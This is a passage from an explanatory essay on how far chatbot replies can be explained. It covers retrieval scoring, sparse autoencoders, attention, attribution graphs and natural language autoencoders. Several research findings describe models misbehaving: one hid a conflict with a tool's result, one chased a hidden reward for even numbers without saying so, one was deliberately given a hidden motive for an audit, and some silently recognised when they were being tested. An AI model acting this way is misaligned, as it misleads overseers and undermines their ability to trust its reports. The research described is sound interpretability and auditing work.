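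Yüksel and Kamps used this method to compare an encoder before and after extra training on a specialist subject. For a question about gold as a hedge against inflation, words such as "what", "is" and "french" raised a document's score with the ordinary encoder, while "finance" lowered it. After training on financial questions, "hedge" and "gold" stood out. With biomedical papers, the words of a paper's title lowered its score before retraining and raised it afterwards, probably because the training texts all began with their titles. This is useful for a developer to know, but as Yüksel and Kamps acknowledge, there is no standard way to measure whether such attributions are right, and they examined only a few queries closely. Their results suggest that the method is workable but don't establish that it is accurate.

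Another approach changes the retriever so that developers can see which words it matches. ColBERT keeps a separate embedding for every token, finds the best match in the stored text for each query token, and adds up the scores of these matches. Developers can draw the matches as lines between the two texts. Opitz and colleagues warn that this picture can mislead because each token's embedding also contains information from the words around it, so a strong match between "fare" and "fare" may be due to the neighboring word "bereavement".

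### Naming the concepts in an embedding

Several groups have tried to explain scores by concepts instead of words. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an embedding into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero. They hope that each entry in the list stands for one recognisable idea.

Park and colleagues trained theirs on the embeddings of about 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and half a million queries. Training minimised the squared difference between each original embedding and the version rebuilt from its active entries. The long list had 32 times as many entries as the embedding, and in the sparsest version about 32 of them were active for a typical text. For each entry, a language model then wrote a short description of what the passages that activated it most strongly had in common.

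For a query about when the "womb" rises during pregnancy, the right passage used only the word "uterus", and BM25 missed it. The query and the passage both activated an entry described as "Uterine anatomy and health significance", which makes the match easy to understand.

Park and colleagues tested the descriptions on people. Annotators who saw the descriptions for one passage, with their strengths, picked that passage out of ten in 94.3% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second test, annotators saw a query and two passages, again with descriptions, and correctly identified which passage the retriever had ranked higher in 90% to 94% of cases.

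Someone could do well on the second test just by judging which passage answers the query better. In one version, though, the retriever had preferred an irrelevant passage to the relevant one, so that approach would give the wrong answer. Annotators still got 92.1% right, which is good evidence that people learned something about the retriever itself from the descriptions.

However, the descriptions cover only part of each embedding. When Park and colleagues ran searches with the rebuilt embeddings, performance fell to 80% of the original on their main measure. With 128 active entries it recovered to 90%, but the entries became less distinct, which made the explanation harder to read. In one test, a language model had to pick the odd one out of ten passages, nine of which activated the same entry. It succeeded 86% of the time with 32 active entries and 76% with 128.

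Bouchacourt and Brison used concepts to diagnose an error in a way that developers can use. A query asked which laboratory tests newborn patients on oral retinoids need, and how often. The passage with the answer ranked only 23rd. Entries for "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" had favoured a wrong passage that used those terms more explicitly, while "infant health" had favoured the right one.

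In their successful example, a query about the impact of kidney stones on quality of life, one of the active entries is labeled "pandemic impact", although the query has nothing to do with a pandemic. The entry presumably responds to studies of how something affects people's lives, and its label came from the texts that activated it most. Someone who read only the label would misunderstand what drove the match.

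### Testing whether the concepts matter

A description can be convincing without identifying what produced the score. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by intervening. To make a document's implicit content easier to find, a language model first writes a summary of each training document, a statement of its purpose, and a set of questions and answers about it. Small networks then learn to predict the embeddings of these three texts from the document's own embedding. A sparse autoencoder extracts concepts from each of these embeddings, and the explanation lists those active both in the query and in at least one version of the document.

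For a query about Karl Marx's account of profit, an ordinary sparse autoencoder produced "Detailed explanations of concepts", which would fit almost any textbook, while Xetrieval produced the more specific "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

That second concept was active only in the predicted embeddings, but the retriever calculated its score from the document's original embedding alone. Cai and colleagues therefore removed the part of the original embedding that lay along the directions of the listed concepts and calculated the score again. Similarity to the query fell on all seven datasets, one of which consists of dialogues, and the average drop was larger than with the same number of concepts from the ordinary autoencoder. Keeping only the part they had removed raised the similarity. Concepts that were active in the document but not in the query had the opposite effect.

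This comes closest to a test of faithfulness among the evidence on dense retrieval here, because it changes the numbers that produce the score and observes the result. However, it tests sets of directions and not their labels, which language models wrote and judged. The method also needs access to the embeddings, so an airline that rents a search service and sees only its rankings can't use it.

*IMRNNs* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2026) explains only the changes that two small added networks make to an encoder's embeddings, which is narrower than its title suggests. The encoder itself stays the same. One network uses the query to adjust every document's embedding, and the other uses the documents to adjust the query's. For each text, the method takes the difference between the embedding before and after adjustment, maps it back into the encoder's original space, and finds the vocabulary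 words closest to it.

For the query "What currency is used in Mexico?", the adjustment lowered the score of a page about the peso from 0.94 to 0.87 and the score of a page about weather from 0.39 to 0.05. The words for the first page included "peso" and "Mexico", and those for the second included "raining" and "sky". The adjustments also improved retrieval by an average of 6.35% on a common measure of ranking quality.

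These keywords describe only the adjustment. The encoder had already scored the peso page far above the weather page, and the method doesn't explain why. The keywords also include noise, such as "airport" for the peso page, "innate" for the weather page and "ridges" for the query. Saxena and colleagues say that users will often have to filter the list, and that nobody has a systematic way to recognise the spurious words. Removing the words that make no sense selects for plausibility, so it is a poor way to find out what the network did.

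Opitz and colleagues conclude in their survey that no method for explaining similarity scores is guaranteed to be faithful, and they advise treating each as a separate piece of evidence. An explanation that passes both a word-level and a concept-level check deserves more trust than one from a single tool.

### Scores with readable parts

Developers can also choose a neural score that is readable in part. SPLADE, which Clavié and colleagues describe, has a network give each text a weight for every word in a vocabulary, including words that don't occur in the text. A message with "reimbursement" might get some weight for "refund". The score is again a sum over words:

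`score(q, d) = sum over vocabulary words j of w_j(q) × w_j(d)`

The table of named rows is back, so a reader could see that "refund" decided the match even though the customer never typed it. The reader still couldn't see why the network added the word.

Other systems do the same with concepts. Park and colleagues treated their autoencoder's entries like words, scoring them with a formula similar to BM25's. On a measure that gives 1 for a right passage in first place, ½ for second and so on, this reached 0.368, compared with 0.183 for plain BM25 and 0.411 for the original dense retriever. Clavié and colleagues built a vocabulary of 32,768 such entries from individual tokens. Searching with it worked better than the usual cosine for both ordinary dense retrievers they tested. A score with separable parts therefore need not be much worse than a dense retriever's usual score, and may be better.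 The sum is exact in these systems, but its parts have names like "entry 14861", and a person has to rely on someone's description of what each entry means.

In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) give every number in an embedding a meaning from the start. Each number is the answer, 1 or 0, to a yes/no question such as "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" The most detailed version has 13,914 questions. Adding questions made the embedding work better but gave a person more to read. To reduce the reading, they arranged the questions in levels, so that one general question can stand in for several specific ones.

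The answers come from a model that works on an ordinary opaque embedding. For the search query "what level is blood pressure too low", the model answered yes when asked whether "the article" was likely to be used in academic settings. A reader can see that this answer is odd but can't see how the model arrived at it. With an ordinary embedding alone, a reader couldn't see even the odd answer.

### What someone can find out about a chosen reply

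With either kind of matching, the content of a reply is something a person wrote in one earlier conversation. If the airline kept the records, it can look up who wrote it, when and to whom.

The range of possible replies is just as clear, because the chatbot can only send sentences from the store. An employee can list all the replies, read them and delete the false ones. But checking each reply by itself isn't enough. "Yes, you can" may be true of refunds but false of the bereavement fare, and the list doesn't show which customers will get it. The airline can reduce the danger by storing replies that name their subject. A passenger who asks about the bereavement fare and reads "Yes, you can claim a refund after your flight" may notice the mismatch.

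The two versions differ in how fully an investigator can explain the steps that led to the reply. With TF-IDF, the investigator can recalculate the choice by hand from the message and the store as it was at the time. The current store won't do, because every conversation added since then has changed the weights. With dense retrieval, the investigator also needs the exact version of the encoder. Repeating the calculation then confirms that this stored question had the highest score, but doesn't explain why the encoder produced that score.

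Wahde and Virgolin count retrieval-based chatbots among the interpretable systems, but by their own standard a word count is an interpretable part and a neural encoder isn't. Whether a retrieval-based chatbot's choices can be inspected therefore depends on how it matches a user's message to stored text. A buyer who hears that a chatbot "only uses approved answers" knows that the answers can be inspected, but not whether the matching can.

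Matching by shared words also makes it easier to predict which changes to the input would have changed the reply. For the four-question chatbot, a short calculation shows that choosing "before" or "after" makes no difference. With an encoder, someone has to try both. Testing matters because encoders are known to handle small but important words poorly. Opitz and colleagues report an experiment in which search models ranked documents that differed only by a negation, and most did no better than chance. An encoder might well treat "you can claim after the flight" and "you cannot claim after the flight" as nearly the same.

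Adding an entry to correct one wrong answer can cause another. Suppose the airline adds a fifth question to the TF-IDF store, "can I claim a bereavement fare after I have flown", with the reply "No, please claim before you fly". The passenger's question now scores 0.99 against the new entry and 0.48 against the old one, so she gets the right answer. But someone who asks "Can I claim the bereavement fare before I have flown?" now also gets a no, because that question scores 0.86 against the new entry and 0.56 against the old one, which would have correctly answered yes. "Before" still has no weight, while "have" and "flown" each add 0.28 to the new entry's score. From this breakdown, the airline can see that it needs to store the same question with "before" and the reply "Yes".

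Dense retrieval is easier to correct in one respect. Each embedding depends only on its own text, so adding a stored question leaves all the other scores unchanged, whereas adding one to the TF-IDF store cut the weight of "claim" from 1.39 to 0.92. But the airline can't work out in advance which messages will match the new question. It can only test the wordings it can think of, and it has to test them all again if it switches to a new version of the encoder, because every score may change.

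## How neural generators write a reply, and why it resists explanation

Researchers who wanted chatbots to learn from conversations mostly began with retrieval, because generating text took more computing power and training text than they had. This changed when graphics processors made it practical to train large networks, according to Scotti, Sbattella and Tedesco's *A Primer on Seq2Seq Models for Generative Chatbots*.

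In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Google researchers Vinyals and Le (2015) built an early neural generator by training a recurrent neural network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. A recurrent network reads a message one token at a time and updates a list of numbers as it goes. After the last token, this list had to represent the whole message. The network then wrote its reply one token at a time, feeding each token back in to get the next.

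Vinyals and Le's network could answer that a cat has four legs and that the sky is blue. But when they asked about its job, it said it was a lawyer, and when they asked what it did, it said it was a doctor. In an AIML file, an author could find both sentences and delete one, but this network contained only parameters. Most of the questions it answered did not appear in its training text either.

### From a question to a list of scores

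Today's generators also write one token at a time, but nearly all of them use a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Suppose the passenger asks one of them, "Can I claim the bereavement fare after I have flown?"

The program first cuts the question into tokens. A common word like "after" is usually one token, while "bereavement" may become two or three. The program then looks up each token in a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. Each row is a list of numbers called an embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, each embedding has 768 numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them.

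The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, *attention*, moves information between tokens. In "Maria left her phone at home", an example from Wahde and Virgolin, the token "her" should draw heavily on "Maria". To make this possible, the network computes three shorter lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. The attention weight that token i gives to token j is

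`weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)`

where q_i is the query of token i, k_j is the key of token j, and d is the length of these lists. Softmax is a function that turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The network multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. In a generator, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which do all this side by side with different parameters, so one head might link "flown" to "after" while another links it to "I".

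The other part of the layer, a feed-forward network, works on each token separately. It expands the token's numbers into a longer list, sets negative entries to zero or close to it, and compresses the result again. Researchers usually call the entries in the longer list neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information, while the feed-forward parts transform it and often retrieve facts.

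Both parts add their results to the token's existing numbers:

`h_after = h_before + attention output + feed-forward output`

This running total, the *residual stream*, passes to the next layer. After the last layer, the program compares the total at the final token of the text with every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score for each token that could come next.

### How chance picks the words

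Suppose only three tokens have scores worth considering: "Yes" with 2.0, "No" with 1.0 and "You" with 0.5. The program uses softmax again to turn these scores into probabilities:

`probability of token i = e^(score_i / T) / (e^(score_1 / T) + e^(score_2 / T) + ...)`

T is the *temperature*, a setting the developer chooses. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65. They add up to 11.76, so "Yes" gets 7.39 / 11.76, or 63%.

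| First word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 63% | 84% |
| No | 1.0 | 23% | 11% |
| You | 0.5 | 14% | 4% |

The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, the first word of the reply to the same question is something other than "Yes" in over a third of runs, and two passengers who ask it will get different first words slightly more than half the time. A lower temperature makes the top-scoring token more likely. The first word doesn't always determine the answer, since "You" could begin either "You can" or "You cannot".

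The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one, so every later word depends on the earlier draws. A deadline and instructions for the form are likely continuations after "Yes" but much less likely after "No". A random draw may therefore be part of the reason a chatbot invented a deadline.

The randomness is the easiest obstacle to remove. If the airline logs the random numbers along with the model version and the conversation, an investigator can in principle replay the reply exactly. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the option with the highest score. But a replay shows only that "Yes" had a high score. AIML can also pick replies at random, but a person wrote every reply it can choose from.

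Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the network could in principle produce any sequence of tokens. With Vinyals and Le's vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^50 possible ten-word replies. Many programs discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, but that still leaves far too many replies to list. The airline can ask the question a thousand times and estimate how often the chatbot makes the false promise, but it can't read every possible reply as it could with a retrieval-based chatbot.

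### What training puts into the numbers

In *pretraining*, the network repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text. Suppose it gives the probabilities above and the text actually continues with "No". Training measures the error with a *loss*:

`loss = −ln(0.23) = 1.47`

The loss would be 0 if the network had given "No" a probability of 100%. Reducing the loss means raising the score for "No" and lowering the others. The push on each score equals the gap between the network's probability and the correct one: 0.77 upwards for "No", 0.63 downwards for "Yes" and 0.14 downwards for "You". An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and training adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it.

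Vinyals and Le measured what this achieves using *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing among. On conversations from an IT helpdesk, their network reached a perplexity of 8. A model that predicted words from human-readable counts of short word sequences reached 18. The network's lower perplexity means it predicted better, but nobody had written down what it used to do so.

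A network that predicts text well may still answer questions poorly. Vinyals and Le noted that people converse to exchange information and reach longer-term goals, which next-word prediction doesn't capture. Developers therefore train a pretrained network further, typically on example conversations and then on feedback. People rate or compare replies, and training makes the kinds they preferred more likely. Wahde and Virgolin note that the feedback can be as simple as marking an answer good or bad.

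Tuning on people's ratings can make a network much more helpful, but the ratings don't record why people gave them. Someone who doesn't know the airline's policy might rate a friendly yes with instructions above a short no. Enough such ratings would make the chatbot more likely to make false promises, although nobody had decided that it should.

To fix the fault, the airline could tune the network on correct answers about bereavement fares. But this changes parameters that also help produce answers about refunds and baggage, so the airline would have to test those answers again. A new AIML category can also take over messages that an older one used to answer, but the author can read both patterns.

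It is equally hard to trace where the yes came from. GPT-3 learned from hundreds of billions of words. Someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 760 years for each hundred billion, compared with about seven years for the subtitles Vinyals and Le used. Even if a search found a page with a promise to accept late bereavement claims, this wouldn't show that the page caused the reply. The network might have combined another airline's refund policy with the usual phrasing of customer service.

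### An exact sum with unhelpful rows

The residual stream offers something that looks like the score breakdown for a retrieval-based chatbot. Because each layer only adds to the total, Barez and colleagues can write the final numbers as a sum:

`h_final = embedding + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs`

An investigator can therefore divide the score for "Yes" among the parts of the network. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, the table would have 157 rows: one for the embedding, 144 for the heads and 12 for the feed-forward parts. (Transformers also rescale the numbers along the way, so the breakdown has to treat the rescaling for the given input as fixed.)

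In the TF-IDF table, a row such as "bereavement: 0.300" refers to a word the passenger typed. In a neural generator's table, a row might read "layer 7, head 3: 0.12". That head worked on the output of the six layers before it, which had already mixed information from many tokens. To explain the 0.12, the investigator would need another table for the head's inputs, then more tables for the entries in that one, and so on back to the embeddings.

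No one could do the whole calculation by hand, as Lipton's test of simulatability requires. At one multiplication per second, calculating a single GPT-3 token would take about 5,500 years.

### Neurons that respond to several things

The rows are hard to read partly because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. If each neuron stood for one concept, an investigator could check whether the "bereavement" and "after" neurons had been active.

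A leading explanation is *superposition*. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neuron values and letting the combinations overlap. Here is an invented example with three concepts and only two neurons:

| Concept in the text | Value of neuron 1 | Value of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Funeral | 1 | 0 |
| Baggage | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tuesday | −0.5 | −0.87 |

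To test for a concept, the network multiplies each neuron's current value by the matching value in the concept's row and adds up the results. If the text mentions only a funeral, the test gives 1 for "funeral" and −0.5 for each of the others. A later step can set the negative results to zero, which leaves only "funeral". If the text mentions a funeral and baggage, the neuron values add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The test then gives 0.5 for both concepts and −1 for "Tuesday", so it still picks out the right concepts, but more weakly. If the text mentions all three, the neuron values add up to zero and the information is lost.

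So the scheme works if few concepts occur at once and the network can tolerate some interference, the same two conditions that *From Approximation to Emergence* gives. It works best for rare concepts. However, a person who sees a value of −0.5 in neuron 1 has to look at both neurons to tell whether it means baggage or Tuesday.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) recounts that researchers have shown superposition occurs in small networks built for the purpose. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons also occur in networks with capacity to spare, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

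Some neurons that appear to mix unrelated concepts may be responding to one word with several meanings. A neuron that responds to both a financial bank and a river bank counts as evidence of superposition under standard measures. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most neurons shared by two senses of a word were responding to the word itself, whatever its meaning. This suggests that such measures overestimate superposition, though it doesn't explain a neuron that responds to both cities and dates.

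Single neurons are equally hard to interpret whatever the cause. The cause matters more to people who build tools for separating the concepts, because several of those tools were developed mainly because of superposition.

### The dispute over attention weights

Each attention weight corresponds to a particular token, so researchers used to highlight the words with the largest weights as the reasons for an output.

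Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks that classified texts or answered questions about them. One network rated a film review as negative and gave the word "waste" a large weight. Jain and Wallace found that a very different set of weights, which emphasised "was" instead, produced the same output. In most of their tests, the attention weights also agreed only weakly with how much deleting each word changed the output.

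Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the result about weak agreement but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had made up new weights for each text without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to give the same outputs with different weights. These weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did, and they were usually less useful than the originals to a simpler model that had to rely on them. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may provide *an* explanation, even if it isn't the only one.

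Neither experiment used a chatbot, but later work on generators has mostly supported the sceptics. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed four small language models so that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks received more attention. Attention rose by 16% to 24% in the models for which they report the increase. Two models performed no differently, one gave mixed results, and one may have become worse. However, they confirmed the increase only between nearby tokens, but looked for better performance over longer distances.

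*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases in which a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases in which it used the word anyway. On average, the words "Do not" received the same small share of attention, 0.006, in both. Attention weights are part of the calculation and show where a head took information from, but not what the information was or what the rest of the network did with it.

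### A network trained to imitate ELIZA

Explanations of ordinary neural generators are hard to judge because nobody knows in advance what the network has learned. Friedman and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks to imitate a program that people can read. They generated a random script in ELIZA's format with 32 templates, using the 26 letters of the alphabet as words. They then used ELIZA's rules to produce 100,000 training conversations. Transformers with 8 layers and 12 attention heads per layer learned to predict ELIZA's replies from these conversations without seeing the script.

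Friedman and colleagues also worked out in theory how a transformer could do what ELIZA does. They described two possible mechanisms, and designed tests to tell them apart, for each of three tasks: copying the user's words, cycling through replies and using the memory queue.

To copy a word such as "hate" from the user's message, a transformer could use an *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and copies the token that came next. It could instead calculate the position of the next token to copy, then copy the token at that position.

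The two mechanisms give different results when the text repeats itself. Suppose the network must copy "c d e c d f" and its induction head looks at the last two tokens. After the first "c d" it correctly writes "e". After the second "c d" it finds the first "c d" and writes "e" again. A network that calculated positions would correctly write "f".

Networks trained on text with little repetition did well on similar text but much worse on repetitive text, as one would expect if they used induction heads. Their attention scores also favoured matching content over the correct position once at least three tokens matched. Given the 2019 dispute, attention scores alone would be weak evidence, but here they are consistent with the errors. A network trained on moderately repetitive text performed best across different kinds of text, and it was the only one that still favoured position when long stretches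 matched. The networks therefore learned different mechanisms for the same ELIZA rules, depending on the conversations used to train them.

A transformer could cycle through a template's replies by counting how often the template has matched, as ELIZA does, or by finding the last reply it gave from that template and using the next one in the list.

To find out which method the networks used, Friedman and colleagues changed one of the earlier replies in the conversation. A network that counted matches would ignore the change, but the trained networks almost always continued from the altered reply. For example, suppose a user of the DOCTOR script has already received "Why do you think I hate you" and "You like to think I hate you - don't you". If someone replaces the second reply in the transcript with the first, ELIZA still moves on to "What makes you think I hate you". A network like these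 would give "You like to think I hate you" again.

**The memory queue.** A transformer could tell whether a stored memory is still available by tracking how many are waiting, or by checking its earlier replies to see how many it has already used. When Friedman and colleagues replaced a reply that used a memory with a stock remark, the networks almost always used the same memory again at the next opportunity, because they were relying on the transcript in place of ELIZA's hidden queue.

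The networks also made mistakes that ELIZA never makes. They quickly learned to choose the right rule in almost all cases but took longer to learn to apply it. They made more errors when they had to copy more tokens, when a memory came from further back, or when the conversation had used the memory queue more often.

When a message matched no template, the networks always gave the right stock remark if the conversation had stored no memories, but often gave the wrong one if they had used the memory queue and it was now empty. In the training conversations, every unmatched message moved ELIZA one place down its list of stock remarks, even if ELIZA answered with a memory. A network that relied on its previous stock remark to choose the next would therefore lose its place after a memory, which would explain the errors.

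Friedman and colleagues tested this explanation by generating new conversations in which the list advanced only when ELIZA gave a stock remark. Networks trained on these conversations performed better overall, and their accuracy on stock remarks fell much less after heavy use of the queue. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because it predicted which change to the training data would help.

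A neural network trained to imitate even a short, readable program can learn a different procedure, with errors that nobody would find by reading the original program. If an airline trained a network on transcripts of its old pattern-based chatbot, it couldn't assume that the old rules described how the new chatbot worked.

The analysis was possible because the researchers knew the target program, so they knew which tasks to look for, could describe possible mechanisms for each, and could generate conversations that distinguished between those mechanisms. Even so, they compared only the mechanisms they had thought of, and they acknowledge that they did not trace these in full through the network's parameters or check whether real conversational models use them. The airline's chatbot has no script to start from, so an investigator would have to discover what procedure the network follows when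 it answers a question about fares before she could test how it carries out that procedure.

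## What tools for looking inside a neural generator can show

The airline's neural generator has no script to read, but an investigator with full access can record its activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing the passenger's question. Researchers have several methods for converting these numbers into a readable form. Other methods search for the training text that influenced a reply.

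### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoders that some researchers use to explain search embeddings also work on a generator's activations, where the entries in the long list are called features. They try to undo the kind of mixing in the invented two-neuron network, which stored "funeral" as (1, 0), "baggage" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "Tuesday" as (−0.5, −0.87). A typical version trains by minimising

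`loss = |h − rebuilt h|² + λ × (f_1 + f_2 + ...)`

where h is the activation, each f is the strength of one feature and can't be negative, and λ sets the penalty for using many features.

The penalty is necessary because different lists of strengths can rebuild the same activation. Suppose the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 1 for "funeral", 1 for "baggage" and 0 for "Tuesday" rebuild these values, and so do strengths of 2, 2 and 1. The first list adds up to 2 and the second to 5, so the first has the smaller penalty and training favors it. In a real network nobody knows the right list of concepts, and the list with the smallest penalty may not be the one the network uses.

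Once a person or a language model has named the features, researchers can strengthen or remove one and see whether the output changes as its name predicts. They can also replace the network's original activation with the rebuilt one and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The features available at the time therefore left out much of what the models used.

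Barez and colleagues list further failures. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. A narrow feature can also replace a broader one on some text, so a feature for airlines might stay at zero whenever the text names Lufthansa. Retraining the autoencoder from different random numbers can also produce different features. This would be awkward in a dispute, since two experts could examine the same chatbot and report different sets of concepts.

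### Attribution graphs

A list of features describes one point in the calculation. An attribution graph, a method Anthropic published in 2025, traces how features at one layer contribute to features at later layers and finally to the next token. The researcher supplies a prompt and the token the model produced after it. The method then draws a diagram connecting the prompt's tokens, the active features and the output, with a number on each arrow showing the size of the contribution.

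To draw the graph, researchers replace the network's feed-forward parts with a trained substitute made of features, and hold the attention weights fixed for that prompt. The substitute's mistakes appear in the graph as unexplained "error" entries. The graph improves on the table with rows like "layer 7, head 3: 0.12" because many of its entries have names. But it describes the substitute, so researchers check it by changing the same features in the original network.

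Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used such a graph to investigate a misreported result. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which they rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active on the original question, before the tool ran. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result but contributed less to the answer.

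An airline whose chatbot wrongly said yes would likewise want to know whether the answer came from the fare database or from the network itself. However, each graph covers only one token of one reply. Checks that disable part of the network can also mislead, because other parts may compensate, which is called *self-repair*. An unchanged output therefore doesn't prove that the disabled part was irrelevant.

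### Natural language autoencoders

Someone still has to interpret the features and arrows. A May 2026 paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is mainly about a tool that writes its explanations in prose.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt in which one activation replaces a word's embedding, and writes a few short paragraphs about that activation. It does not receive the passenger's question. The *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the original activation from those paragraphs alone, so any information that passes between the two copies has to be in the text.

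Training reduces the reconstruction loss:

`loss = average of |h − R(z)|²`

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which a text earns a higher reward the smaller the reconstructor's error is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the results as the fraction of variance explained:

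`variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of |h − mean activation|²)`

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Plain copies of the model write nonsense at first because they have never encountered an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with a warm-up. Another Claude model writes summaries of text snippets, and the verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token. The reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The warm-up gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even the best explanations leave about a fifth of the variance unaccounted for.

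The loss doesn't reward text for being true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm-up, the texts turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. The researchers checked the finished versions for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

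Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's explanation of the activation at the line break, before the second line began, mentioned a rabbit. This alone is weak evidence that the model had planned the rhyme, since "rabbit" is easy to guess from "carrot" and "grab it". The researchers therefore edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break.

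With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, though, and some lines were garbled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer.

Adding numbers derived from the word "mouse" might also make that word more likely whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. Researchers asked the model for an odd number but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit hadn't named any number. Small changes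 to the prompt also affect how often the model gives even answers, but random steering had less effect than the edit.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. Russian appeared in the explanations even at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the language of the reply appeared in the explanations well before the reply began, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared.

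The NLA led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. They then searched the training data and found such examples, which supported the hypothesis independently of the NLA.

The explanations also contain false details. One explanation of the carrot couplet included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Further training didn't noticeably reduce the rate of false statements.

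An investigator can catch an invented quotation by rereading the prompt, but she has nothing to check an explanation against if it says that the model took the bereavement question for one about refunds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbalizer is a black box and might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. An NLA's explanation is post hoc and written by a second neural generator. The reconstruction score ties it to the activation more closely than an ordinary self-report is tied, but doesn't guarantee that any particular sentence is true.

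The method is still useful for finding leads. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a contest in which AI auditors investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, most audits failed, but auditors with NLAs identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools.

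Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognised a test without mentioning it. Such signs appeared in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding and on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Although nobody can verify these figures, the signs became less frequent or stayed level in all eleven tests when the researchers rewrote the prompts to seem more realistic, as one would expect if the signs reflected actual recognition.

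NLAs also require a lot of computation. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer generates around 500 tokens for every activation, so explaining each token of a 200-token exchange with the airline would produce about 100,000 tokens of text.

### Tracing a reply back to training text

The Russian replies led to the training data because the researchers already had a suspicion. Two other kinds of tool start from the output.

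OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches a model's training text for long passages that appear word for word in the model's reply, then displays the documents that contain them. Anyone can check a match by reading it. If the airline's chatbot had promised a "refund within 90 days of travel" and the training text included a page from another airline's website with the same words, the investigator would have a strong lead on where the promise came from.

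However, stock phrases like "please fill in the form" match very many documents, and a reply that rewords its source may not match any. A match also does not show that the document caused the reply.

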